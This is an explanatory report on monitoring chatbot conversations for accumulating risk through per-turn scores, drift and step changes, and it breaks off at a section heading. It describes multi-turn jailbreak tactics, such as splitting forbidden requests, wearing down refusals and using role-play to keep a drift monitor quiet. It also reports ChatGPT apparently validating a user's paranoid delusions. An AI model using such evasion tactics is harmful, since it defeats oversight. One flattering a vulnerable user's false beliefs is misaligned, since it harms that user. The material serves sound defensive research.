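# Monitoring risk across a whole conversation: drift, turning points and step changes in per-turn safety scores

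## Why a conversation is scored turn by turn and then as a whole

Conversation-level risk monitoring checks whether an exchange between a person and an AI chatbot is becoming harmful as a whole, either while it runs or afterwards. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Developers train these chatbots to decline dangerous requests and add separate software that checks what users ask and what the chatbot answers. The simplest checks look at one message at a time, but some conversations do harm even though each message looks acceptable on its own. To find these conversations, a monitor scores each turn (one user message and the reply) and tracks how the scores change from turn to turn.

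### What a filter does with a single message

A typical filter is a classifier, often a small model, that gives a piece of text a risk score. In this report the score is a number between 0 and 1, with higher numbers meaning more risk. The developer picks an alarm threshold, say 0.7, and the system acts when a score reaches or exceeds it. Otherwise the conversation continues. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), ChatGPT blocks replies that its classifiers flag as going against the model's safety training. According to a December 2025 Anthropic post on user wellbeing, a classifier on Claude.ai scans active conversations for signs of suicidal thinking and brings up a banner with helplines.

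Such a filter can fail because the score is wrong. OpenAI wrote that when harmful content got through, the classifier had usually underestimated its severity, and that the company was tuning its thresholds in response. A filter can also fail when every score is correct. Suppose a user asks how recently widowed people go about dating again. That question should get a low score whatever the user intends, and a threshold low enough to block it would also block everyone who asks for honest reasons.

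A score that takes the earlier turns into account would help. A local score is computed from one turn alone, while a context-conditioned score is computed from the whole conversation up to and including the present turn. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, write that most guardrails judge each exchange in isolation. That may now be too strong, since their own survey lists several moderation models that take in the conversation. Anthropic has also used a context-conditioned method since June 2026. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe how a short instruction after each of Claude's replies has the model assess the safety of the conversation so far. The purely local filter is therefore better understood as a baseline than as a description of what every company uses.

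### Two ways for harm to spread over many turns

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) recommends ways to test models for safety. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* recounts one of its cases, in which a user preparing a romance scam gradually presents it as an attempt to help a recently widowed family member find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless on its own, but together they can reveal an intention to target vulnerable people.

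There is some evidence that splitting up a request in this way gets the user more help. When AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested language models on romance scams, the impersonation of chief executives and identity theft, requests broken down into benign-seeming queries drew more assistance than explicit ones. This advantage was over a low base, because overall the models gave minimal practical help with complex crime compared with an ordinary web search. Models fine-tuned to remove their safety training helped substantially more.

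The pieces can also be spread across separate conversations. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that Anthropic's older safeguards for business customers with strict data-retention terms screened requests one at a time, and that the company has added a layer that looks for malicious patterns across requests.

A vulnerable user can come to harm gradually without anyone intending it. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of a 56-year-old former technology worker who killed his mother and himself in August 2025, after months of exchanges with ChatGPT. In conversations he had shared online, the chatbot appeared at several points to validate his paranoid beliefs that his mother had poisoned him and was secretly monitoring him. Such a report can't establish how much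 the chatbot contributed, but it does show why single messages are hard to judge in these cases. A sympathetic answer to a frightened person is usually a good one, but the fiftieth sympathetic answer to the same false belief may not be. Morrin and colleagues also point to harms that can occur when nothing in the text is overtly unsafe, such as compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people.

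### A formal definition

Mishra and colleagues name the general phenomenon *Conversational Risk Accumulation* and give it a definition in terms of measurable quantities. A session S is a sequence of turns t₁, …, tₙ. A label y(S) is 1 if the session as a whole violates the policy in question and 0 if it does not. A function g gives each turn a local score between 0 and 1, and a second function G scores a turn given everything that came before it. The session shows accumulated risk if all of the following hold:

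1. The session is harmful: y(S) = 1.
2. Every local score stays below the turn threshold τ: max g(tᵢ) < τ.
3. Some history-based score reaches the session threshold θ: there exists a G with max G(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) ≥ θ.

Mishra and colleagues sort the ways this can happen into five types. A user may fragment a forbidden procedure into innocent sub-questions, or reframe a refused request again and again until the model gives way. Harmless facts about a person may add up to something that identifies them. The aim of the conversation may migrate by small steps from a permitted one to a forbidden one. Or a user may plant misleading instructions early on that shape later replies. (The paper goes on to build detectors and a benchmark of harmful sessions with harmless counterparts.)

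Under this definition, whether a session counts as accumulated risk depends on the filter as well as on the session, because a sharper g or a lower τ can catch the same session at a single turn. The history-based condition is very weak as written. It requires only that *some* G reach the threshold, and a function that gives every turn of every conversation a score of 1 would meet it. For the condition to be meaningful, the same G must also stay below θ on harmless conversations, which the formula leaves out. Most of the difficulty of building a monitor lies in meeting that requirement.

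### The argument for trajectories over end points

The most developed argument for looking at the whole series comes from psychiatry. Morrin and colleagues, most of whom work at King's College London, made it in an April 2026 Viewpoint in *JMIR Mental Health*. They criticise how developers and researchers test chatbots for mental-health safety. Most tests run a scripted dialogue of one or a few turns and then grade the last reply. Medical schools, they note, don't assess trainee doctors on the last sentence of an interview. The cases that clinicians worry about develop over days or weeks, and a grade at the end cannot show when the trouble began or how it grew. They cite work in which relational behaviour by the chatbot, such as talk of a "relationship" with the user, usually first appeared after the second turn and then escalated.

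They ask evaluators to grade the whole dialogue, to report what happens at each turn (for instance, how far each reply confirms a delusion and when the chatbot first offers help), and to check short tests against much longer conversations. Newer multi-turn tests tend to use five turns, and the longest that Morrin and colleagues describe, from OpenAI, has 40. By contrast, a sixteen-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025 had exchanged more than 3,000 messages with ChatGPT about his mental health and suicidal thoughts over several months.

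The article offers little evidence about how common such harm is, and acknowledges this by calling for clinical surveillance to move from anecdotes to rates. Its argument about measurement seems sound. If harm builds up over a conversation, a single measurement at the end loses the information someone would need to step in. The article would keep end-point checks for acute dangers, where one reply can cause the harm.

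Two people can write much the same words in very different states of mind, and some of the patients at highest risk say the least. A monitor that uses only the transcript will therefore miss some of these patients, however it combines its scores. For this reason, Morrin and colleagues want researchers to measure people's certainty, agitation and sleep as well.

### What developers have said about long conversations

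OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent but, many messages later, give an answer that goes against its safeguards. Two months later, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in longer conversations, on a test set it had chosen for a high likelihood of failure.

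In Anthropic's figures from December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 98.6% of the time to single messages with a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but only 86% of the time in multi-turn scenarios. For the older Opus 4.1, the rate fell from 97.2% to 56%.

A gap of this size could arise even if the models don't get worse as a conversation goes on, because a longer conversation offers more chances to fail. A model with a steady 98.6% chance of replying well at each turn, independently of the other turns, would reply well at all ten turns only about 87% of the time (0.986¹⁰ ≈ 0.87). The comparison is also rough because the two tests used different prompts and asked for different things. Morrin and colleagues describe better evidence of degradation, an OpenAI graph in which the share of desirable replies from the August 2025 version of GPT-5 dropped as the number of earlier messages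 rose. The October version's share was steadier.

Either explanation is reason enough for a monitor to score every turn. Anthropic's advice of November 2026 follows the same logic. According to Business Standard, the company's simulated conversations fail if the model gives an inappropriate reply at any point. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes the company as explaining that people extract harmful information by escalating gradually, and that a model that does well on the first message may fail by the fifth.

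OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) says that a request that looks ordinary alone can mean something very different after earlier signs of distress. By May 2026 the company was training directly for this problem, and it reported that safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. These figures come from internal tests, and the company did not give the starting rates.

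### Three invented conversations

Three made-up conversations, each with ten per-turn risk scores, illustrate the problem. In conversation A, each message goes slightly further than the one before. Conversation B is ordinary for five turns, then moves abruptly to a risky subject and stays there. Conversation C is harmless but contains one grim question of the sort a crime novelist might ask. A and B count as unsafe, and C counts as safe.

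| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (drift) | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.298 |
| B (step) | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.298 |
| C (harmless, one spike) | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.168 |

A filter with a threshold of 0.7 raises no alarm in A, B or C. With a threshold of 0.45, it fires at turn 9 in A, turn 6 in B and turn 5 in C.

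The alarm in C is a false alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe conversations in which the monitor raises at least one alarm. At a threshold of 0.45 it is one out of one, even though nine of C's ten turns passed. Power is the share of unsafe conversations in which the monitor raises an alarm, and at 0.45 it is two out of two. At 0.7 both are zero. No threshold in between does better, because the highest score is 0.50 in both A and B but 0.62 in C. Any threshold low enough to catch A or B also flags C, and one between 0.50 and 0.62 flags only C, the novelist's conversation.

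Detection delay is the number of turns between the onset turn, where the harmful pattern begins, and the alarm. In B the onset is clearly turn 6, and at 0.45 the delay is zero. A has no obvious onset. An annotator who marks turn 2, where the scores first rise, gets a delay of seven turns, and one who marks turn 5 gets a delay of four. Either way, the alarm comes with only one turn left.

The mean of C is well below the means of A and B, because one spike counts for little among ten turns. But A and B have the same mean, 0.298, so an average cannot distinguish a slow climb from a sudden jump or show a reviewer that the place to look in B is turn 6. The mean of all ten turns also comes too late to prevent anything. A running average, recomputed after every turn, is about the simplest history-based score. With a session threshold of 0.25, it raises an alarm at turn 8 in both A and B and none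 in C, where it peaks at 0.216. If the scores in the table are local, A and B therefore meet the definition of accumulated risk with τ = 0.7 and θ = 0.25. However, the alarm in B comes two turns later than it did with the fixed threshold, and 0.25 separates C from A and B so cleanly only because it was chosen after looking at all three series.

Real monitors face the same trade-off on a larger scale. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% measures power, but against another classifier rather than human reviewers. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful and both rates hold, then among 100,000 conversations the monitor would catch 78 of the 100 harmful ones and raise 999 false alarms, about thirteen for each harmful conversation it catches.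 OpenAI compares this to testing for rare diseases, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

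## What a per-turn score measures

Two monitors that score each turn between 0 and 1 can give the same turn very different scores without either being wrong. They may score different text, use different amounts of the earlier conversation, or estimate different things. These choices also affect the shape of the series of scores, so a developer has to settle them before looking for drift or sudden changes.

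### One turn, six scores

Suppose the user in conversation B spends five turns improving a dating profile and mentions at turn 3 that he keeps three profiles under different names. At turn 6 he asks how to tell early on whether a match has savings, and the chatbot suggests some casual questions that tend to reveal a person's finances. Six scorers might give turn 6 these invented scores:

| Text that goes in | What the score estimates | Score |
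|---|---|---|
| User's message | Harmful intent | 0.35 |
| Chatbot's reply | Harm done by the reply | 0.15 |
| Message and reply | Harm done by the exchange | 0.46 |
| Conversation so far | Harmful intent | 0.80 |
| Conversation so far | Harm done so far | 0.55 |
| Conversation so far | Probability that the conversation ends badly | 0.65 |

With an alarm threshold of 0.7, only one of the six raises an alarm. The reply alone looks like ordinary dating advice. The question makes it more worrying, and the three names make the question more worrying still. If the chatbot had declined to answer, the reply would score nearly zero, but the message would still score 0.35. Someone deciding whether to suspend an account for fraud would probably care more about the user's intent. When a user is in a mental-health crisis, the reply matters more, because the user has done nothing wrong.

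A score for the user's message is also available before the chatbot answers, so the system can still block the reply. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, score only the user's messages for this reason. Their scores therefore miss any evidence that appears only in the reply.

Data sets for training and testing classifiers differ in the same way. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (Qiu and Li, 2026) tests a detector on four of them. Two have labels for single prompts. Another, BeaverTails, has labels for a question together with its answer, so the same question can count as safe with one answer and unsafe with another. A classifier trained on BeaverTails therefore measures something different from one trained on prompts alone, even if both outputs are called "harmfulness".

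The probability that a conversation ends badly needs the most care. Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, define it as

pₜ = Pr(y = 1 | x₁, …, xₜ),

where x₁ to xₜ are the messages so far (they count each message as a turn) and y is 1 if the whole conversation is a jailbreak. A jailbreak is an attempt to get a chatbot to produce content that it should refuse. Hu and colleagues point out that data sets disagree about y: in some a malicious attempt is enough, and in others the chatbot must have given in.

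If y depends on the chatbot giving in, then the correct probability is 1 after the first harmful reply and stays there, even if the next twenty turns are about recipes. Before that reply, a well-calibrated forecast can't rise predictably. If conversations that look alike at turn 4 score higher on average at turn 5, then the forecast at turn 4 was too low. The forecast will still rise in conversations that turn out harmful and fall in those that turn out safe. A score for harm done can rise predictably, since a user can escalate by the same amount at every turn.

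### Classifiers and judges

A trained safety classifier labels text as, for example, "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability it assigns to the label can serve as the score. Llama Guard 3, an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta, checks messages against a fixed list of unsafe categories. Collecting labelled examples for training is the main expense. Once trained, the classifier computes each score in a single pass, and it is often much smaller than the chatbot.

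That pass takes more computation when the input is the whole conversation. Standard language models compare every token (a word or piece of a word) with every other token, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. Hu and colleagues give the example of 24 messages with 256 tokens each, which require about 37.7 million comparisons in each layer of the network if processed together, but about 1.6 million (24 × 256²) if processed separately. Their detector first processes each message separately. A small second network then combines the resulting summaries and uses individual words where needed.

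On a test set of 14,038 conversations, this detector caught 92.1% of jailbreaks and flagged 2.8% of safe conversations. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 78.3% and flagged 5.8%. The comparison favours the detector somewhat, because Hu and colleagues had trained it on nearly 100,000 conversations, many from the same public collections and attack families as the test set. These figures are for verdicts on whole conversations, so they don't show how good the detector's scores would be partway through a conversation.

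Training a classifier to score the latest reply in context requires examples that show where a conversation went wrong. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a paper on AI companions, uses a judge, a language model instructed to score text against a written scale, to find the first offending reply. The prefix (the conversation from its start up to a given turn) that ends just before this reply becomes a safe example, and the prefix that ends with it becomes an unsafe one. The paper discards all later turns. This should teach the classifier to recognise where trouble starts, but it provides no examples of what follows, so whether the score stays high once the companion behaves properly again depends on how the classifier generalises.

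A judge can also produce the scores directly. It takes the text and a set of instructions and returns a number, often with reasons and quotations. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses scoring definitions for conversations that run to almost 5,000 words and cover 39 kinds of behaviour. A developer can rewrite such definitions in an afternoon, whereas changing a classifier would require new training data. Anthropic's self-assessment method works similarly, with the chatbot itself as the judge.

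The drawback of scoring each prefix is that a large model has to process much more text. For ten turns of equal length, scoring each turn alone means processing ten turns' worth of text, while scoring each prefix means processing 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55. For a hundred turns, the figures are 100 and 5,050. Storing the computation for earlier turns avoids some of this work, but the extra compute is one reason researchers still score exchanges in isolation, as Weilnhammer and colleagues did.

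### Scores from inside the model

A language model turns its input into long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, before it produces text. To get a score from these, researchers run harmful and harmless prompts through the model, average the activations for each group and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. The result is a direction v that separates the groups. A new turn with activations h gets the score h · v, which is larger the further h lies in the harmful direction. Scoring a turn this way adds almost no computation, but it requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders have only for models with published weights.

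A direction learned from single prompts may not keep its meaning as a conversation goes on. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) studied three fairly small open models under three automated attack methods. They found that the models' internal signals of harmfulness shifted over the conversation and often lined up poorly with directions learned from single prompts. Harmful and harmless conversations became easier to separate towards the end, and the separation was clearest when the model had the full conversation as input. The study is correlational, so it can't establish that the shift makes the attacks succeed.

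*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes a similar effect for factuality. Over simulated conversations, information that a model represented as factual at the start could end up represented as non-factual, and vice versa. The representation of generic information unrelated to the conversation mostly stayed the same. A monitor's reading of 0.3 may therefore indicate a different level of risk at turn 40 than at turn 2. A rise in the scores could come from a riskier conversation or from a change in how the model encodes it. Scoring long, harmless conversations would be a useful check for the second cause.

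### GAUGE and output probabilities

Before each token of a reply, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. *Do You Feel Comfortable?* (Park, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to look for emotional escalation in chatbots for children. Its method, GAUGE, records how likely each word on a list of emotion words was at each step, including words the chatbot never used. A mildly worded reply can therefore get a high score if the model gave darker words enough probability.

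The calculation has two stages. For a reply of T tokens, let rₖ be the list of log-probabilities of the emotion words at step k. Their average over the reply is z = (1/T) Σ rₖ. In the calibration stage, GAUGE goes through dialogues with labels and adjusts a list of weights λ after each reply:

λ ← (1 − β)λ + α · S · ẑ.

Here ẑ is z rescaled to length 1, S is +1 for harmful dialogues and −1 for safe ones, α controls how fast the weights change, and β controls how fast the influence of old examples fades. Each update moves the weights towards the word pattern of a harmful example or away from that of a safe one.

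In the second stage the weights are fixed, and GAUGE computes two scores for each new reply. The Negative Risk Shift is the cosine of the angle between λ and z, which is close to 1 when the reply's pattern resembles the harmful pattern. The Absolute Risk Potential is Σ λᵢZ(zᵢ) / Σ λᵢ, where Z expresses each word's log-probability as a distance from its usual value. This second score should detect replies that dwell on dark emotions even if the direction hardly changes. A weakness of the formula as written is that negative weights can make the denominator small or negative. With only two words, weighted 0.8 and −0.6, the denominator is 0.2, so the formula multiplies the weighted total by five. With weights of 0.6 and −0.8, the denominator is −0.2, so the formula also reverses the sign.

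GAUGE adds only 2–3% to the running time, since the chatbot has to compute the probabilities anyway. Its accuracy is modest. On DiaSafety, a collection of dialogues in which the danger mostly depends on context, it reached an AUC of 0.67, against 0.59 for Llama Guard 3. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On MinorBench, a set of harmful requests that children might make, GAUGE missed 6% and Llama Guard 3 missed 97%, but that test counts only misses, so a detector that flagged everything would score perfectly.

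Park and colleagues acknowledge that empathy can register as risk. "I understand why you feel hopeless" may be a good reply, but it contains the kind of word that raises the score. The fixed word list also leaves out much slang and all emojis, which is a drawback in a tool for young people.

### Distances between texts

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Embedding models are small, so this takes little compute. Mishra and colleagues embed the user's stated aim at the start, embed a summary of the conversation at each later turn, and use the distance between the two (from 0 to 2) as one of their signals. By itself, this distance measures change of subject, so a user who moves from holiday plans to tax returns would get a high score, while one who asks increasingly dangerous questions about the same chemical might get a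 low one.

Qiu and Li bring the score closer to risk by training the embedding model to pull harmful and harmless texts apart. They then group the examples of each kind and store the centre of each group as a prototype. A new text gets a distance d_h to the nearest harmful prototype and a distance d_b to the nearest harmless one, and its score is

p = exp(−d_h/T) / [exp(−d_h/T) + exp(−d_b/T)].

Here T is a setting that controls how sharply the score changes, not the length of a reply. Suppose a text is closer to the harmful prototype by 0.3. With T = 0.1 it gets a score of 0.95, and with T = 1 it gets 0.57. Qiu and Li tried both values. Since the same text can get such different scores, a score between 0 and 1 need not be a probability in any useful sense.

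### What history adds and what it blurs

*DailySafe* (2026) shows what a local score can't capture. It changes one earlier user message in each of 60 everyday conversations. In one case, the user wants to drive into a garage with 2.10 metres of clearance, and has said earlier that the vehicle is either 2.26 or 2.00 metres high. The final request is the same in both versions, so any score computed from that request alone must be the same too. Four current models that had the full conversation supported the plan in 3–17% of trials when it was dangerous and in 71–85% when it was safe.

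Qiu and Li measured how much a detector benefits from seeing earlier user messages. They replayed 896 conversations from a data set in which attackers disguise words with a cipher and spread their instructions over several messages. Some of the harmless conversations also contain toxic words. At each turn, the detector scored either the current user message or all user messages so far, and a conversation was flagged if any turn's score reached the threshold. When the detector scored all messages so far, the false-alarm rate fell from 51.2% to 22.0% (96 fewer false alarms) and the share of harmful conversations missed fell from 6.3% to 4.2% (12 fewer misses).

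Both kinds of error fell, which changing the threshold alone could not normally achieve. Still, some of the gain may come from the test setup, because Qiu and Li had chosen the threshold on complete prompts, and an accumulated history resembles a complete prompt more than a fragment does. A second classifier in the same test flagged every conversation with or without the accumulated history.

More context can also make a score worse at detecting attacks. Sheta and colleagues tested one scoring method on human-written attacks and ordinary conversations. The method calculates how a model's parameters would have to change to make it answer "Sure", and compares the result with the pattern typical of harmful prompts. On Llama 3.1 8B, scoring one message at a time and keeping the highest score gave an AUC of 0.81. The AUC fell to 0.79 with two messages at a time, 0.76 with three, and 0.74 with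 the whole history. Sheta and colleagues think the harmless messages dilute the signal. On Qwen2.5-7B, the whole history did slightly better than single messages (0.59 against 0.56), but neither was much better than chance.

History probably helps if the scorer can pick out the parts that matter. Hu and colleagues have some evidence for this. When they combined the messages with a plain average instead of a network, the share of jailbreaks caught fell from 92.1% to 75.6%.

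Even a scorer that uses history well makes the series harder to interpret. The prefixes at turns 9 and 10 share nine turns, so one bad turn can keep every later score high. Two simple history-based scores, the running average and the running maximum, show this effect on conversations B and C.

| Turn | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, local score | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
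| B, average so far | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| C, local score | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| C, highest so far | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

A running average makes B's sudden jump look like a slow climb. If each turn is instead given the highest score so far, the novelist's single grim question shows up as a lasting step. A judge or classifier that scores the whole conversation up to each turn may behave like either of these or a mixture of the two, and its developer often won't know which.

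One compromise is to supply the whole conversation but ask for a score of the last message only. *TRACE* (2026) adapts Llama Guard 3 this way. It also instructs the model to treat a harmless-looking message as unsafe if the conversation is steering towards harm, so earlier turns still affect the score. Where resources allow, a monitor could also record a local score. In the dating example, the gap between the two scores for intent, 0.35 and 0.80, shows how much the earlier turns changed the meaning of the question.

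### Scales and log-odds

Judges often score on a scale from 1 to 10. This scale is ordinal, so a 9 is worse than a 6, but the gap between them may not equal the gap between 6 and 3. Averages and slopes assume equal gaps. For example, a conversation with scores 3, 3 and 9 has a mean of 5, and one with scores 5, 5 and 6 has a mean of 5.33, so the second looks riskier. But if a 9 is bad enough to count as 12, the order of the scores stays the same and the first conversation has the higher mean, 6.

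Treating the gaps between scores as equal sometimes makes little difference in practice. Weilnhammer and colleagues analysed their scores this way, then repeated the main analysis with a model that uses only the order of the scores, and their broad conclusions held. This is reassuring for average differences between groups of conversations, but less so for finding the exact turn at which one conversation changed.

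Scores that are probabilities have a different problem, because large changes in the odds look small near 0 and 1. A rise from 0.99 to 0.999 looks tiny, but the odds of harm go from 99:1 to 999:1. The log-odds transformation, log[p/(1 − p)], stretches the ends of the scale. It gives 0 for a probability of 0.5, about 2.2 for 0.9 and −2.2 for 0.1. In conversation A, the score rises by 0.04 both at the start, from 0.10 to 0.14, and at the end, from 0.46 to 0.50. In log-odds, the early rise is 0.38 and the late one is 0.16, so a climb that looks steady in the original scores slows down after the transformation.

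Log-odds are useful mainly because evidence adds up on that scale. If a new message is three times as likely in a harmful conversation as in a safe one, given everything before it, the log-odds rise by log 3 ≈ 1.1 from any starting point. That raises a probability of 0.10 to 0.25, or one of 0.50 to 0.75. Converting Qiu and Li's score to log-odds gives (d_b − d_h)/T, the difference in distances divided by T.

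Scores of exactly 0 or 1 have infinite log-odds, so developers have to limit scores to a range such as 0.01 to 0.99. The transformation also can't turn a rating into a probability. Dividing a judge's rating of 7 by 10 gives 0.7, but only a comparison with labelled conversations could show whether 70% of such cases are harmful.

### Several risks in one number

A single score has to combine risks that may be largely unrelated. Weilnhammer and colleagues had a judge rate conversations on 13 aspects of mental-health risk, such as encouraging delusions, inviting dependence and helping with reckless plans. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sums of the ratings that capture the most variation. The first sum, which ran roughly from good therapeutic quality to generally concerning behaviour, captured 62.4% of the variation. The second captured 8.5% and separated dependence,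 avoidance and reassurance from stigma and harm to others. Simulated users with mania or psychosis tended towards one end of this second sum, and those with depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder towards the other.

A single number is therefore a reasonable summary of how bad a conversation is, but it gives little indication of what is wrong with it. It can also hide a change. If a chatbot's support for reckless plans falls from 8 to 2 while its encouragement of dependence rises from 2 to 8, the average of the two stays at 5. Weilnhammer and colleagues warn of a similar trade-off, in which making a chatbot more empathetic might reduce overt harm but increase dependence.

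Some scales give opposite failures the same score. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) scores safety awareness from 1 to 5, with higher scores for safer behaviour. A 1 or 2 can mean that the chatbot helped with a harmful aim or that it refused everything without a useful explanation. If a chatbot swung from one failure to the other, its scores could stay flat.

Keeping a separate series for each risk avoids this, but it gives the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. With 13 independent series, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, about 12% of safe conversations would set off at least one alarm (1 − 0.99¹³ ≈ 0.12). The real figure would probably be lower because related risks tend to rise together.

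## Drift: slow change across turns

A monitor that scores the risk of every turn can look for drift, a gradual change in the scores over many turns. No single turn accounts for much of a drift. In conversation A, where the scores climb from 0.10 to 0.50, the largest change between neighbouring turns is 0.06, or 15% of the total rise. In conversation B, where the scores jump at turn 6, one change of 0.33 makes up 89% of that conversation's total rise. Researchers measure drift in several ways, and each measure also reacts to things that aren't drift.

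### The slope of the scores

The simplest measure is the slope of a straight line fitted by least squares, meaning the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the scores. For scores x₁ to xₙ the slope is

b = Σ(t − t̄)(xₜ − x̄) / Σ(t − t̄)²,

where t̄ is the mean turn number and x̄ is the mean score. With ten turns, t̄ is 5.5 and the denominator is 82.5. The numerators for A, B and C are 3.71, 4.53 and −0.22, which gives slopes of 0.045, 0.055 and −0.003 per turn.

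The slope separates the novelist's conversation C from the two unsafe ones, which the highest score could not do. However, it ranks B above A, although B doesn't drift. Similar scores would usually give the same ranking, because a jump halfway through a conversation produces a steeper slope than an even climb of the same height. Over ten turns, an even climb of height h has a slope of h/9, or about 0.11h. A jump of height h after the fifth turn has a slope of 12.5h/82.5, or about 0.15h, since the first five scores are all at the low level and the last five are all at the high level. A steep slope therefore shows that later scores tend to be higher than earlier ones, but not whether they rose gradually or all at once. To establish drift, an analyst also has to fit a step and check that the line fits better.

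The slope misses steady risk too, because it is zero for a conversation that scores 0.6 at every turn. It is also sensitive to single scores near either end of a conversation. If the novelist had asked the grim question at turn 10 instead of turn 5, swapping those two scores, C's slope would be 0.027, more than half of A's. A rise of 0.40 over a hundred turns has a slope of only 0.004, so slopes from conversations of different lengths can't be compared without accounting for length.

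During a conversation, a monitor can compute the slope over a sliding window of the last w turns. With w = 5, the three conversations give these slopes:

| Turn | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (drift) | 0.044 | 0.043 | 0.045 | 0.047 | 0.046 | 0.047 |
| B (step) | 0.003 | 0.071 | 0.107 | 0.103 | 0.070 | 0.005 |
| C (one spike) | 0.101 | 0.054 | 0.004 | −0.051 | −0.106 | −0.003 |

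The steadiness of A's slope is a better sign of drift than its steepness. At turn 5, a slope threshold of 0.04 would catch A but also flag C. By turn 10, B's window contains only high scores, so its slope is almost zero even though the risk is still near 0.5.

A window delays detection for two reasons. There is no full window before turn w, and after a change the window still holds old turns that pull the estimate towards the old pattern. A shorter window reduces both delays but makes the slope noisier. If the scores vary randomly around the line with standard deviation σ, independently from turn to turn, the standard error of the slope is

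σ / √[w(w² − 1)/12].

With σ = 0.05, the standard error of the slope is 0.022 for a four-turn window and 0.0055 for a ten-turn window. A's slope of 0.045 is only about twice the error with four turns and about eight times the error with ten. But in a ten-turn conversation, a ten-turn window gives no estimate until the conversation is over.

### Distance from the opening request

Mishra and colleagues measure drift with three signals, none of which is a slope of risk scores. The first is the embedding distance between the user's opening request and the current state of the conversation:

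S₁(t) = 1 − (e₀ · eₜ) / (‖e₀‖ ‖eₜ‖).

Here e₀ is the embedding of the opening request and eₜ is the embedding of a summary at turn t. The distance measures change in subject, not risk, so a harmless change of topic raises it, and a user with a harmful aim from the start can keep it low.

Mishra and colleagues tested the signal on artificial eight-turn conversations, matching each type of harmful conversation with harmless ones of the same length on similar topics. They scored each conversation by its largest distance from its opening. The AUC was 0.99 when users split a forbidden procedure into fragments, 1.00 when they wore down the chatbot's refusals, and 0.00 when they collected facts about a person. In that last type, every harmless conversation moved further from its opening than every harmful one did. For all three types combined, the AUC was 0.55.

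The harmless twins in the third group asked about historical figures such as Marie Curie. Mishra and colleagues suggest that name-recognition software found more people and places in these conversations than in the harmful ones, which used invented names. That could explain why a signal based on names failed, but not why the embedding distance failed, because the distance doesn't use that software. The wording of the templates seems a more likely cause. When a language model paraphrased them, the AUC for this group rose from 0.00 to 0.31. Results that depend this much on wording are weak evidence about real conversations, even in the two groups where the distance worked almost perfectly.

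Attackers can also keep the distance small on purpose. In a later version of the test, some users first got the chatbot to play a character and then made the harmful request within the role-play. The topic hardly changed, and the AUC was 0.65.

### What the chatbot has disclosed

The second signal keeps a record of what the chatbot has revealed about each person or organisation. Every attribute has a weight for its sensitivity, from 0.05 for public facts to 0.35 for restricted ones. If wₖ is the total weight disclosed about entity k, and aₖ is the share of its attributes disclosed, the signal is

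S₂ = Σ wₖaₖ² / Σ wₖᵐᵃˣ,

where wₖᵐᵃˣ is the weight of a complete profile. Squaring the share makes the last few disclosures count for much more than the first few. Suppose a profile has six attributes: name and employer (0.05 each), job title (0.10), location and contact details (0.20 each), and daily schedule (0.35). The first three give a score of 0.05. With location and contact details the score rises to 0.44, and with the schedule it reaches 1.

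This suits cases where no single answer is sensitive but the collection is. It does not detect a change of purpose, so a long, harmless conversation about a public figure can score highly. The score may also be easy to lower. If the denominator covers everyone mentioned so far, a user with one complete profile could halve the score, from 1 to 0.50, by getting the chatbot to name a second person.

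### A falling trend of refusals

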